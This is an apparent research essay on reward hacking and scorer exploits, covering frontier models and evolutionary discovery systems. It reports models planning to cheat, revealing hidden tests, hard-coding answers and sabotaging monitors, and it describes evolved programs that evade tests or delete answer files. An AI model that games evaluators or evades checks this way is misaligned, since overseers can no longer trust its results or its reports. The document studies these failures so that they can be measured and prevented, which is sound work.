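The most direct evidence is a reasoning record in which the model describes the error and decides to use it. We can infer much less from a record that doesn't mention the error. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. When the institute asked them afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Researchers can also monitor the model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, including episodes where the model never mentioned grading.

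Another test is to close a loophole and see what follows. An agent that immediately tries a second and third route to the same file probably represents the file as something worth reaching. The test is less useful for a fixed loop, because blind selection also finds new exploits after a repair. Dharna and colleagues recount how simple game-playing agents went on to exploit bugs in the simulated physics after researchers walled in their playground. The failed attempts help distinguish the two cases, because a blind search should produce many irrelevant variants before one gets through, while a system that represents the block should direct most of its attempts at it.

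An investigator can also restate the rule. METR did this on a task where OpenAI's o3 model planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs. In the table Rogero reprints, the rate stayed at 80% after "Please do not cheat", fell to 70% after "Please do not reward hack", and rose to 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer likely intended. With 20 runs, a difference of ten percentage points is only two runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that explicit prohibitions substantially reduced exploitation across its tasks but did not end it.

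If behaviour changes, the system represents the rule well enough to apply it. If nothing changes, it may have failed to connect the rule with what it was doing, or it may have understood and carried on. METR therefore asked o3, after it had planned to cheat on another task, whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no all ten times. Apparently safe actions can also come from misunderstanding the task, as *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns.

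Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs instead of its instructions. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the second, these preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. With a version of o3 from late in a training run without safety training, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The result from the later version is hard to explain unless the model represents the grader, and this evidence does not rely on the model reporting its own motives.

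### Three borderline cases

Suppose the circle-packing evaluator lets circles overlap, or stick out of the square, by up to 0.000001, so that rounding errors do not disqualify valid packings. A program enlarges all 26 radii by half that amount. The packing still passes, and the total rises by 0.000013. This is a scorer exploit if the program's lead depends on it, because the task forbids overlaps. An investigator can check by shrinking the circles until none overlap and scoring the packing again. If the task statement allows the tolerance, using it is within the rules. The result reveals little about what the system represents, since a numerical routine that pushes every constraint to its limit will use up the tolerance automatically. Georgiev and colleagues encountered a similar problem in AlphaEvolve's evaluators, some of which only approximated a condition such as positivity by checking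 it at separate points.

In another system, the evaluator runs each candidate in isolation and returns a score, or an error message if the program crashes. One candidate is written to crash with a message that lists its running time and the circles with the least room, and the next prompt includes that message. None of the three terms applies, because the candidate earns no points, reports only values it computed itself, and does not reduce people's ability to stop the run.

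The content of the message could change that. If it copies out hidden test inputs, it gives them to a model that was not supposed to have them, which is a boundary violation. Højmark and colleagues note that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol using its submissions to reveal hidden tests. If the evaluator awards points for whatever the candidate reports about itself, a false report is a scorer exploit. One verifier in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* had this weakness. A deliberate crash also loses points now to gain information for later. A loop that ranks candidates by their current score would discard the candidate that crashed, so if such crashes keep appearing, the model is the more likely source.

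Finally, an agent can search its own folder for test data. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark built around this situation. Each agent's folder contains a testing script and a file of test cases, and the agent can view, edit and run all of it. The search is not a boundary violation, because the agent was given the folder. Using the test cases to find bugs is ordinary programming, but submitting a program that looks up the expected answers is a scorer exploit.

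An agent that finds hidden tests left there by mistake is harder to classify. The evolved programs in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) did something milder when they used a signal that the researchers had accidentally left in the input. No barrier stood in the way, so "scorer exploit" fits best. But if the instructions put test data off limits, opening the file is a boundary violation even though nothing prevented it.

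An agent may also look for answers and find none. METR saw agents write code to read answers that did not exist and, with some hesitation, counted this as reward hacking. Those agents wrongly assumed that the answers came with the task, so they were not trying to reach something withheld. An agent that knows the answers are off limits and looks for them anyway has committed a boundary violation, whether or not it finds any.

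### Whether scorer exploits are evidence about oversight

The argument about plan search predicts resistance to correction, so clear cases of it are direct evidence. Boundary violations are relevant when the boundary is part of how people keep control, such as a sandbox or a restriction on network access. Scorer exploits support the third premise, that a constraint left out of the ranking does not affect which plans rank highly, but they do not obviously support the second, that high-ranked plans tend to remove obstacles such as oversight. On the strong reading of the argument, even a blind loop's exploit is a small instance of search getting past a constraint, while on the weak reading it counts only if something in the system represented the constraint.

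Rogero, writing for MIRI, treats all of this as one progression, from simple exploits to deliberate cheating to coordinated cyberattacks. Early algorithms found high-scoring behaviour "more or less by accident", and training reinforced it. More capable models find more sophisticated exploits, and often escalate when people block the easy ones. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* adds a mechanism: if training rewards exploits, it also rewards thinking about the limits of evaluation and oversight.

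MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this view in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model knowledge of reward-hacking strategies and trained it on real environments at Anthropic. As it learned to hack, it also began to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. The evidence for a more direct step from gaming to tampering is weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which models trained on increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions, but less than 1% of the time and under artificial conditions that may not arise naturally.

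On the opposing view, a scorer exploit is a specification error, and the remedy is a better evaluator. NIST, the US standards agency, takes roughly this position on testing. Its concern is whether a test measures what it should, so it asks whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that it did. Results from Gabor and colleagues show how much can depend on the evaluator. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded answers on four of the nine problems whose tests contradicted the task or accepted only one of several valid answers, but on only one of the other 145 problems.

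*Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that people use the term for two separate phenomena. In one, training reinforces behaviour that the reward function scores more highly than the developers wanted. In the other, a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it. Each can occur without the other. Training can make a model sycophantic without any cheating, and a model can learn to cheat even when its training labels are perfectly accurate. An exploit is therefore weak evidence that a model is disposed to cheat until someone has looked at how the exploit arose.

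Inoculation prompting, a countermeasure in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, helps to decide between the two views. Rogero reports that it limits the spread to other misbehaviour, though it has gaps and nobody fully understands why it works. If exploiting an evaluator's error were enough to cause sabotage, permission should make little difference. The link therefore seems to depend on the model's understanding of what it is doing. A fixed loop that keeps an accidental exploit has no such understanding to carry over to other tasks, although a model later trained on what the loop kept might acquire one.

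## How to tell where the optimization comes from

When an evolutionary system produces an exploit, the model wrote it and the loop kept it, so one has to measure how far each shifts the results toward high scores to tell which did the searching. One can't tell from the label "evolutionary" alone, as the comparison of FunSearch with AlphaEvolve showed.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, splits optimization into two kinds of process. Both reach a result that a random process would be very unlikely to reach. A selection process can try many candidates, get a score for each and return the best. Trying one candidate does not change how good the next one is, and only the final output matters. A control process takes one course of action, once. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which steers on partial feedback and gets no information about how another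 course would have ended.

Selection is easier to measure than control, because we can compare the winner with a candidate drawn at random. A controller has no list of candidates, so we have to compare what it did with other actions it could have taken, and people can disagree about what those were.

AlphaEvolve's outer loop is almost entirely selection. A persistent agent is mostly a controller, since each step uses time and changes the files it works with next, but it also contains selection. For example, a CORAL agent is selecting when it tests five versions of a packing program and submits the best. Demski describes the same nesting in chess programs, where every move in a real game is final but the program chooses it by searching through many possible moves.

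Selection can also contain control. A good search procedure has to choose which candidate to evaluate next, and Demski points out that it cannot undo that choice, because each evaluation uses up resources. Some older algorithms model which regions of the space score well and choose their next trial accordingly. In AlphaEvolve, the language model makes much of this choice. Demski notes that selection turns into control as the resources needed for each evaluation grow without limit, since the process must then output one possibility and try to make it a good one. A stateless proposer is in this position on every call because it cannot test its reply. It can compare options in its reasoning, but only by predicting how the evaluator would score them, and those predictions can be wrong.

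Demski admits some remaining confusion and suggests that the distinction may classify ways of analysing a system more than systems themselves. The location of the search therefore depends partly on where the analyst draws the line between the outer loop and the proposer. For discovery systems, the evaluator's log is a practical place to draw it. The outer loop chooses among scored candidates, and everything that happens before a candidate gets its official score belongs to the proposer.

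### How much pressure picking the best applies

The simplest outer loop has a model write n candidates independently and returns the one with the highest score. Researchers measure how far this moves the results from the model's unselected output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible candidate, take the logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability before, and then average over the selected candidates. The result is zero if the loop picks at random. For the best of n, the usual formula is

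KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from the candidates' ranks. Let a candidate's rank, u, be the fraction of the model's output that scores below it. An unselected candidate is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n candidates ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the probability density of its rank is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹), or ln n + (n − 1) ln u, over the selected candidates. The average of ln u over these candidates is −1/n, which gives ln n − (n − 1)/n.

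For n = 8,000, ln n is 8.99 and (n − 1)/n is almost 1, so the divergence is about 7.99 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 11.5 bits after dividing by ln 2. Doubling n would add only about one more bit.

This is much less than a working program requires. Specifying a line of 20 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet takes 120 bits. The requirement is lower because many different lines may do the same job, but the best of 8,000 random strings would still almost certainly not run. The model supplies most of what makes a candidate work, and the formula leaves this out because its starting point is the model's output.

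Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier work had treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Picking the best of n can move this model by at most ln 2 (about 0.69) nats, however large n is. The formula is close to the true value when the n samples rarely include duplicates, which is plausible for long programs but less so if the model keeps producing the same few.

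Optimization methods can also have different effects at the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning and found that, at equal divergence, reinforcement learning had produced less of the intended improvement and less of the damage that comes from optimizing a flawed proxy too hard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses KL divergence as a budget for optimization effort, and found that optimizing against a learned reward behaves much like choosing among random draws with noisy feedback.

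An evolutionary loop picks repeatedly, which can apply far more pressure than picking once. Suppose a loop makes 100 proposals in each of 80 rounds, also 8,000 in total, and uses the best of each round as the next parent. Each pick contributes up to 3.6 nats, so the whole chain contributes up to 289 nats relative to one that chooses each parent at random from the proposals. But the picks add up only if the model uses what the loop gives it so that children inherit what made their parents good. If the model ignored the parent, the last program would just be the best of the final 100, and the earlier rounds would have contributed nothing.

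The formula isn't much use for a persistent agent, because an agent that runs 500 experiments and then submits once still has n = 1 and a divergence of zero.

### Splitting a generation's gain in two

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates selection from whatever happens between parent and child. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives its standard form, which can be written as

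change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is any number that describes a candidate, such as its score. Each parent has w children, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the average z of a parent's children minus the parent's own z, and E is an average over all parents. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus w̄ times the average of z. It is positive when parents with a high z have more children.

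Bassett, Potter and De Jong (2004), in *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation*, used the equation to study evolutionary algorithms as they run. In a system like AlphaEvolve, Cov(w, z)/w̄ is the selection term, which the outer loop determines by choosing parents. E(wΔz)/w̄ is the proposer term, the average change the model makes to the parents it receives.

In one example, four parents score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The loop selects the parent scoring 3 once, the parent scoring 4 three times, and the other two never. The model then makes each child score 0.5 higher than its parent.

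| Parent's score (z) | Children (w) | w × z | w × Δz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 1.5 |
| **Average: 2.5** | **1** | **3.75** | **0.5** |

The selection term is 3.75 − (1 × 2.5) = 1.25, and the proposer term is 0.5, for a total of 1.75. This matches the difference between the averages, since the children score 3.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 4.5 and average 4.25, while the parents average 2.5.

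By this account, selection supplied 71% of the gain. But selection alone could not have produced a score above 4, the best that already existed, so the 4.5 came entirely from the model. The model's contribution matters in a discovery system because people want the best candidate.

Bassett and colleagues ran into a related problem. They optimized a standard test function of 30 variables and plotted each part of the algorithm's average contribution. Mutation and crossover, which combines two parents, seemed to contribute almost nothing, and selection seemed to account for all the progress. When they also plotted the spread, they saw that crossover produced children far above and far below their parents, and that the occasional good ones kept the search going. Suppose a model makes 99 children slightly worse, by 0.1 each, and one child better by 5. The model's average contribution is slightly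 negative, even though the next advance depends on the one better child. In a later paper, *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection*, the same researchers adapted the method to track the upper end of the population instead of its average.

The split is also partly a convention. Since w appears in both terms, the proposer term counts only changes to parents that the loop used. *Natural selection. IV* gives the example of very sick individuals whose offspring would differ sharply from them, but who have none, so the measured effect is zero. Similarly, a model might ruin any weak program it was given, but this would not affect the proposer term if the loop never gave it one. An experimenter could check for this by asking the model to edit the rejected parents too.

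### Proposals with a direction of their own

In biology the proposer term is usually negative because most mutations do harm, as Harris (2026) notes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, and selection has to make up for it. Language models change this. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) describes mutation and recombination by a model as learned ways of proposing candidates rather than blind perturbations. According to *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), the models that work best in such a loop make effective local refinements and are not always the strongest models overall.

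*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) tests what programs a model produces without selection. In each chain, the model made 300 successive rewrites of a small program that steers an agent around a grid, and the researchers accepted every valid change. In 87% of these chains, over 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. A classical mutation operator, which replaces part of the program with random code, showed no comparable convergence. The model-written programs converged in all conditions, though how quickly depended on the prompt and the choice of model.

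A model's proposals drift in particular directions even when nothing rewards the drift. These directions need not lead to high scores. But if a form the model often produces happens to contain an exploit, the model will keep proposing that exploit even after it is deleted from the database.

### Inventing an exploit and spreading it

Price's equation works for any attribute, so z can also record whether a candidate contains an exploit, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The mean of z is then the share of candidates that contain the exploit. This application is an illustration, not an established method. It uses the same four parents, with 0, 0, 1 and 3 children.

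| What happens | Share before | Selection term | Proposer term | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parent has the exploit. The model adds it to one of the top parent's three children. | 0% | 0 | +0.25 | 25% |
| The top parent has the exploit, and all its children inherit it. | 25% | +0.50 | 0 | 75% |
| The top parent has the exploit, and the model removes it from one of the three children. | 25% | +0.50 | −0.25 | 50% |

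In the middle row, the average of w × z is 3/4 and the product of the averages is 1 × 1/4, so selection contributes 0.50. The loop tripled the exploit's share while the model only copied.

Selection can only favour an exploit that some candidate already has, so the first copy always comes from the model or from an accident in what it writes. How often the exploit appears without selection indicates how much the outer loop contributed. If it appears in one of every 10,000 unselected proposals, making it the standard result takes at least ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, of selection, so the outer loop has contributed a lot of the optimization. If it appears in one of every four, 1.4 nats are enough, and the loop has mostly passed on what the model was already likely to write. A database that records each program's parent contains most of the data needed to estimate this rate, provided that someone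 can recognise the exploit. The rate may rise as legitimate improvements run out, so it is worth measuring in children of parents without the exploit as well as in fresh samples.

Neither rate reveals whether the model recognised the evaluator's error. That takes the kinds of evidence described earlier, such as reasoning records.

Harris makes a similar division in a model of AI systems that design their own successors. People decide which systems get computing resources but don't control which successors those systems propose. Because a successor may have little in common with its parent, the model replaces random mutation with a one-way path through a tree of possible programs. If deceiving the evaluators makes a system more likely to reproduce, selection favours deception as well as ability. Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria instead of human judgment. That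 would protect against flattery and persuasion, but an automatic evaluator with an error would still reward scorer exploits.

For a persistent agent, the proposer term covers the whole inner loop, including planning, local tests and discarded versions. A large proposer term could then come from one good idea or from hundreds of private trials. Bassett and colleagues describe an extension of the equation that gives each operator its own term, and a similar extension should work for the stages of the inner loop. An investigator could score the agent's first draft, its version after local testing and its final submission, and attribute part of the change to each stage.

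### Evolution against independent sampling

A more direct way to find out what repeated selection contributes is to remove it. The model then writes every candidate from the task description, with no parents in the prompt, and the experimenter keeps the best. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, October 2026) made this comparison for three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve and the newer EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks. Each method ran 40 times on each task, for 200 iterations per run and 600 runs in total, all with the small model gpt-5-mini. The baseline was 8,000 independent samples per task.

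Earlier comparisons usually gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of candidates. Oved and colleagues argue that this favours evolution, because its prompts include the parent program and part of the archive, and they grow during a run. Each evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used about 4,000 to 6,000. With equal tokens, sampling therefore gets about six times as many attempts. The table shows each evolutionary method's best score divided by sampling's best score, given as a range over the three methods.

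| Task | Equal candidates | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast (plan data broadcasts cheaply) | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM (schedule the serving of language models) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

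With equal tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs, narrowly lost one, and led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues suggest that this problem allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones.

Their figures also only partly support their claim that the usual advantage of evolution is largely an accounting artifact. After they removed scorer exploits, evolution led by 6% or less in the same 12 pairs, even with equal numbers of candidates. Counting tokens lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07. The largest correction came from removing the exploits, one of which had made evolution look five times better than sampling on transaction scheduling.

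A small percentage gap can also mean a large difference in quality. On circle packing, where the total is roughly 2.6, a method that trails by 4% is about 0.1 behind. That is far from the record, since the best results of AlphaEvolve and its competitor ShinkaEvolve differ by about 0.0001.

Two further limits of the comparison suggest that evolution's lead could be larger elsewhere. Sampling had nearly stopped improving by the end. The last doubling of samples added nothing on circle packing and at most 3.6% on any task. Evolution was still improving, and the comparison covered only about a fifth of its recorded search, so Oved and colleagues treat their margins as lower bounds. The result also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results on the two mathematical tasks, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three, evolution led by 30% on average. On Cloudcast, where the two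 methods had been nearly equal with gpt-5-mini, the lead was 53% to 59%. All three models are small and inexpensive. A stronger model might make better use of a parent program or need one less, and these experiments cannot determine which.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), a companion paper from the same group in September, asks how best to divide a fixed number of candidates between more runs and longer runs. The best split varied widely. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The ranking of methods also changed with the budget. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last with one run and first with 40. AdaEvolve's best runs on transaction scheduling were only 40 iterations long, so further generations added less than starting a new run. How much of the pressure comes from repeated selection is therefore not a fixed property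 of a method, and a single run gives little evidence of it.

### Keeping the history without the selection

Evolution shows the model earlier programs and selects the good ones, while independent sampling does neither. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) separates these two differences with a baseline that shows the model a random subset of the earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, this baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, and independent sampling did so on four. In Price's terms, the random-history baseline has almost no selection term until the experimenter picks the final winner. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the baselines used Gemini 2.5 Pro for every call while ShinkaEvolve also used cheaper models, and the researchers could afford only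 one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

Gideoni and colleagues' results also show that part of the optimization pressure comes from the people who set up the problem, rather than from the loop or the model. When they reformulated one problem to cover a wider class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, a bigger gain than any of the searches had made under the old formulation. With expert hints in the prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its known circle-packing result in all three runs, compared with one of three without them.

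*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) provides the best evidence that selection does matter. Its method keeps only the best program so far and asks the model for hundreds of edits to it in each round. It has no archive, islands or other devices for preserving variety, yet on circle packing it clearly beat independent sampling and set a record among published methods. This took 14 rounds of 512 edits with a model of only 20 billion parameters. The method also produced the best result on a second problem, while on a third no method stood out. The comparison matched the number of replies and not the number of tokens, which by Oved and colleagues' argument gives the method some advantage.

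*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) studied equation discovery, the task of recovering a formula from data, and found almost no benefit from showing the model its best earlier proposals. With 100 model calls per test case, evolution and independent sampling each solved 16 of the 75 test cases, and the quality of the first proposals predicted very accurately which runs would succeed. Asking the model to combine several good parent formulas reduced the number solved to 11.

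Li then tried a different kind of outer search. A fixed program broke the independent proposals into terms, added some generic ones, and looked for the combination that best fitted the training data. This solved 50 of the 75 cases without any further model calls. It still solved 35 using only the generic terms, with nothing from the language model. Most of the optimization therefore came from the outer procedure, though this was a conventional search over formulas and not a loop that returns winners to a model. It also relied on formulas being sums of reusable parts, which most programs are not.

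### What an equal score implies

Independent sampling still includes one round of selection, because the experimenter keeps the best of up to 8,000 candidates. If evolution does no better than this, selection may still be useful, but feeding the winners back to the model has added little. Selecting once adds at most 11.5 bits of optimization pressure to the model's own proposals. On tasks like PRISM, much of the pressure in a nominally outer-loop system therefore seems to come from the model, whose abilities come from training, itself an earlier outer loop. The search loop contributes considerably more on the Heilbronn problem, and on Cloudcast with Gemini.

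An exploit from a system like AlphaEvolve is not necessarily a product of blind search, since the model may have been likely to write it from the start. Drawing a few thousand fresh samples from the model and counting how many contain the exploit would help show whether it was. If many do, the loop did little more than select one. If none do, the exploit probably depended on the programs the loop had kept, and the next step is to measure how often the model adds it to a parent program that lacks it.

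## Exploits found by selection without planning

Before language models, evolutionary systems usually changed their candidates at random, so neither the proposer nor the outer loop could understand the evaluator. Their exploits are the clearest evidence of what repeated selection can produce without a planner. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, chosen from 90 submissions. Because Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for surprises, the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

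### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

The researcher Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for a computer's resources. Organisms that completed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, and did not want faster copying to distort the results. So whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

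Copying rates stayed level at first and then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Organisms that did not copy during the test passed it, and they then copied quickly in the main environment.

No organism needed to know that it was in a test. Suppose two mutations speed up copying, but one has no effect when a particular input is present, and the test uses that input. The system deletes the mutant that copies faster in the test and keeps the other, which then has more descendants than its slower neighbours in the main environment. Selection therefore favoured any mutation that made organisms copy fast in the main environment but slowly in the test.

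Ofria next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. Copying rates still rose, because organisms began to perform the helpful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of passing the test and, if it passes, still gains an advantage afterwards. Ofria fixed the problem by replacing the separate test with a system that tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

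Of all the cases in the collection, this one comes closest to getting around oversight. The test was meant to remove certain organisms, and organisms evolved that got past two versions of it. It is still a scorer exploit and not resistance to correction, because nothing in the organisms represented Ofria or the purpose of the test. The case partly supports the strong reading of the argument about plan search, since getting past the test did not require a model of the tester. However, it did require that the test run on every mutation over many generations, and that some mutants survive it. Unlike a planner, which might prepare for a test it only suspects, a population can adapt through selection only to tests it has already faced.

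### A program that deleted the answers

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them. In one experiment, it scored candidates by how closely their output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran. The scoring function gave full marks when these files were missing, so that candidate and all the others received perfect scores.

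The deletion was in effect a boundary violation, though no part of the system could have intended one. It required only one accidental edit and permission to delete files. Selection played a limited role, because the deletion raised every candidate's score equally and so gave the loop no particular reason to prefer the candidate responsible.

Two other GenProg results were ordinary scorer exploits. When the tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. When the researchers limited processor time, it produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time.

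Lehman and colleagues note that a loophole is often easier to reach than the intended result. Many edits can make a sorting program return nothing, while few will repair it, so random changes reach the loophole sooner. The same effect appears in legitimate solutions. Robots evolved to drive towards a light often spun their way there, because far more possible controllers produce spinning than smooth steering.

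Restricting what a search can propose does not necessarily restrict what its proposals do to the software that processes them. In 1997, students at the University of Texas entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited. This weakens the earlier point that chess programs are safe because their search space contains only moves, since the same was true of this search space.

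Blind selection also produces the nearest unblocked strategy problem. A researcher who wanted simulated creatures to jump first rewarded the height of their centre of gravity, which sometimes produced tall towers that never moved. He or she then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Evolution produced a long pole with a heavy top, which fell over and swung its foot into the air, for a score nearly ten times as high. In another project, physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon and got one with every atom at the same point. After they corrected their energy model, the search returned a result that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

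### Value plus error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* takes its name from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split a candidate's score into two parts:

U = V + X,

where U is the score, V is the candidate's true value and X is the evaluator's error. Selection responds only to U. Whether a very high U usually means a high V or a high X depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

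Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Candidates with a score of 10 then have an average true value of 5, because two values of 5 are much more likely than a 10 and a 0. Candidates with a score of 20 have an average true value of 10, so stronger selection still produces better candidates.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a given level falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and a very high total most likely comes from one extreme value. Kwa and colleagues consider the average true value of candidates that score above a threshold. They prove that this average approaches that of unselected candidates as the threshold rises, if the error has heavy tails and the true value is independent of it and has sufficiently lighter tails. If the error instead has light tails like those of a bell curve, and the true value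 has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

They also tested two learned reward models (language models trained to grade text) on tens of thousands of samples, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A program that checks other programs probably makes a different kind of error. It may be exactly right about nearly every candidate and enormously wrong about the few that need a check its author left out. A score with a maximum cannot strictly have heavy tails, but the effect is much the same over the range a search can reach.

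For example, suppose that 1 proposal in 2,000 is an exploit that outscores every genuine candidate. The chance that 8,000 independent proposals contain no exploit is

(1 − 1/2,000)^8,000 ≈ 0.018,

so they contain at least one with a probability of 98%, and four on average. The winner is then an exploit, however good the other candidates are. With only 200 proposals, the probability of at least one is about 10%, so a researcher who tries out an evaluator with a short run will usually see nothing wrong.

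This calculation covers only a single choice of the best candidate. An evolutionary loop also uses the winner as a parent, so copies of one exploit can fill the population. The selection term in Price's equation describes this spread.

The proof assumes that value and error are independent, which Kwa and colleagues admit does not seem to hold in practice. With exploits, the dependence often makes the outcome worse, because whatever earns a program its high score, such as returning an empty list or skipping most of the work, also makes it useless. Selection can therefore leave the user with a program worse than a typical unselected candidate.

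The same paper also shows that exploits can occur even when the KL divergence, the measure of optimization pressure introduced earlier, is small. If the error has heavy tails, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its divergence from its starting point shrinks towards zero, because making a rare extreme event slightly more common barely changes the distribution.

### AlphaEvolve's errors in mathematics

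AlphaEvolve replaces random edits with a language model's proposals, but its evaluators can have the same kinds of gaps. Georgiev and colleagues encountered one on the first of the 67 problems they attempted in their study. They asked for a function that pushes a certain inequality between integrals as far as possible, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function for which the estimates were badly wrong, so its score was impossibly high. They would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width.

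In *math discovery at scale*, his account of the study, Terence Tao (2025) calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good" at finding exploits in the evaluators. One problem asked for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place, so the evaluator could not distinguish the distances. The evaluator described in the paper divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so moving corners together makes the score worse. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which each corner had three others at equal distance, but none with four.

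The other repairs vary with the mathematics.

| Problem | Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sofa that fits around a corner in a corridor | The sofa can cut through a wall between the moments that the evaluator checks | Count only the parts that provably stay inside the corridor throughout |
| Seven equal cylinders that all touch one another | Nearly parallel cylinders can exploit rounding errors | Require all contacts to lie within a fixed cube |
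| Points that form no convex polygon with a given number of corners | Rounding errors matter when points nearly coincide or lie almost on a line | Reject such arrangements |
| An uncertainty principle for functions | A fast evaluator that uses rounded decimals is unreliable | Use a slower evaluator with exact fractions |

Whether the same search produces exploits or valid mathematics depends on what the evaluator accepts. Tao generally advises calculating exactly where possible, or with guaranteed upper and lower limits, and awarding the worst score consistent with any remaining uncertainty. This takes considerable human effort, but it worked well for the sofa problem, where AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best known shape. For a three-dimensional corridor, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates. According to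 Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it for 36.

Some of these exploits may have arisen without the model detecting them. Most candidates in the study were search programs, and such a program will keep moving points together as long as the score improves. In that case, a numerical routine inside the candidate finds the exploit, and the model only wrote the routine.

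### How one exploit filled a population

Oved and colleagues audited the 120 runs per task, of 200 proposals each, that they had compared with independent sampling. In the transaction scheduling task, a program has to arrange 300 transactions for high throughput. The top program placed only 3 of them, but the evaluator did not check that the schedule was complete and gave it a score of 21,277, about five times the best result from independent sampling. The best programs that placed every transaction scored around 4,400.

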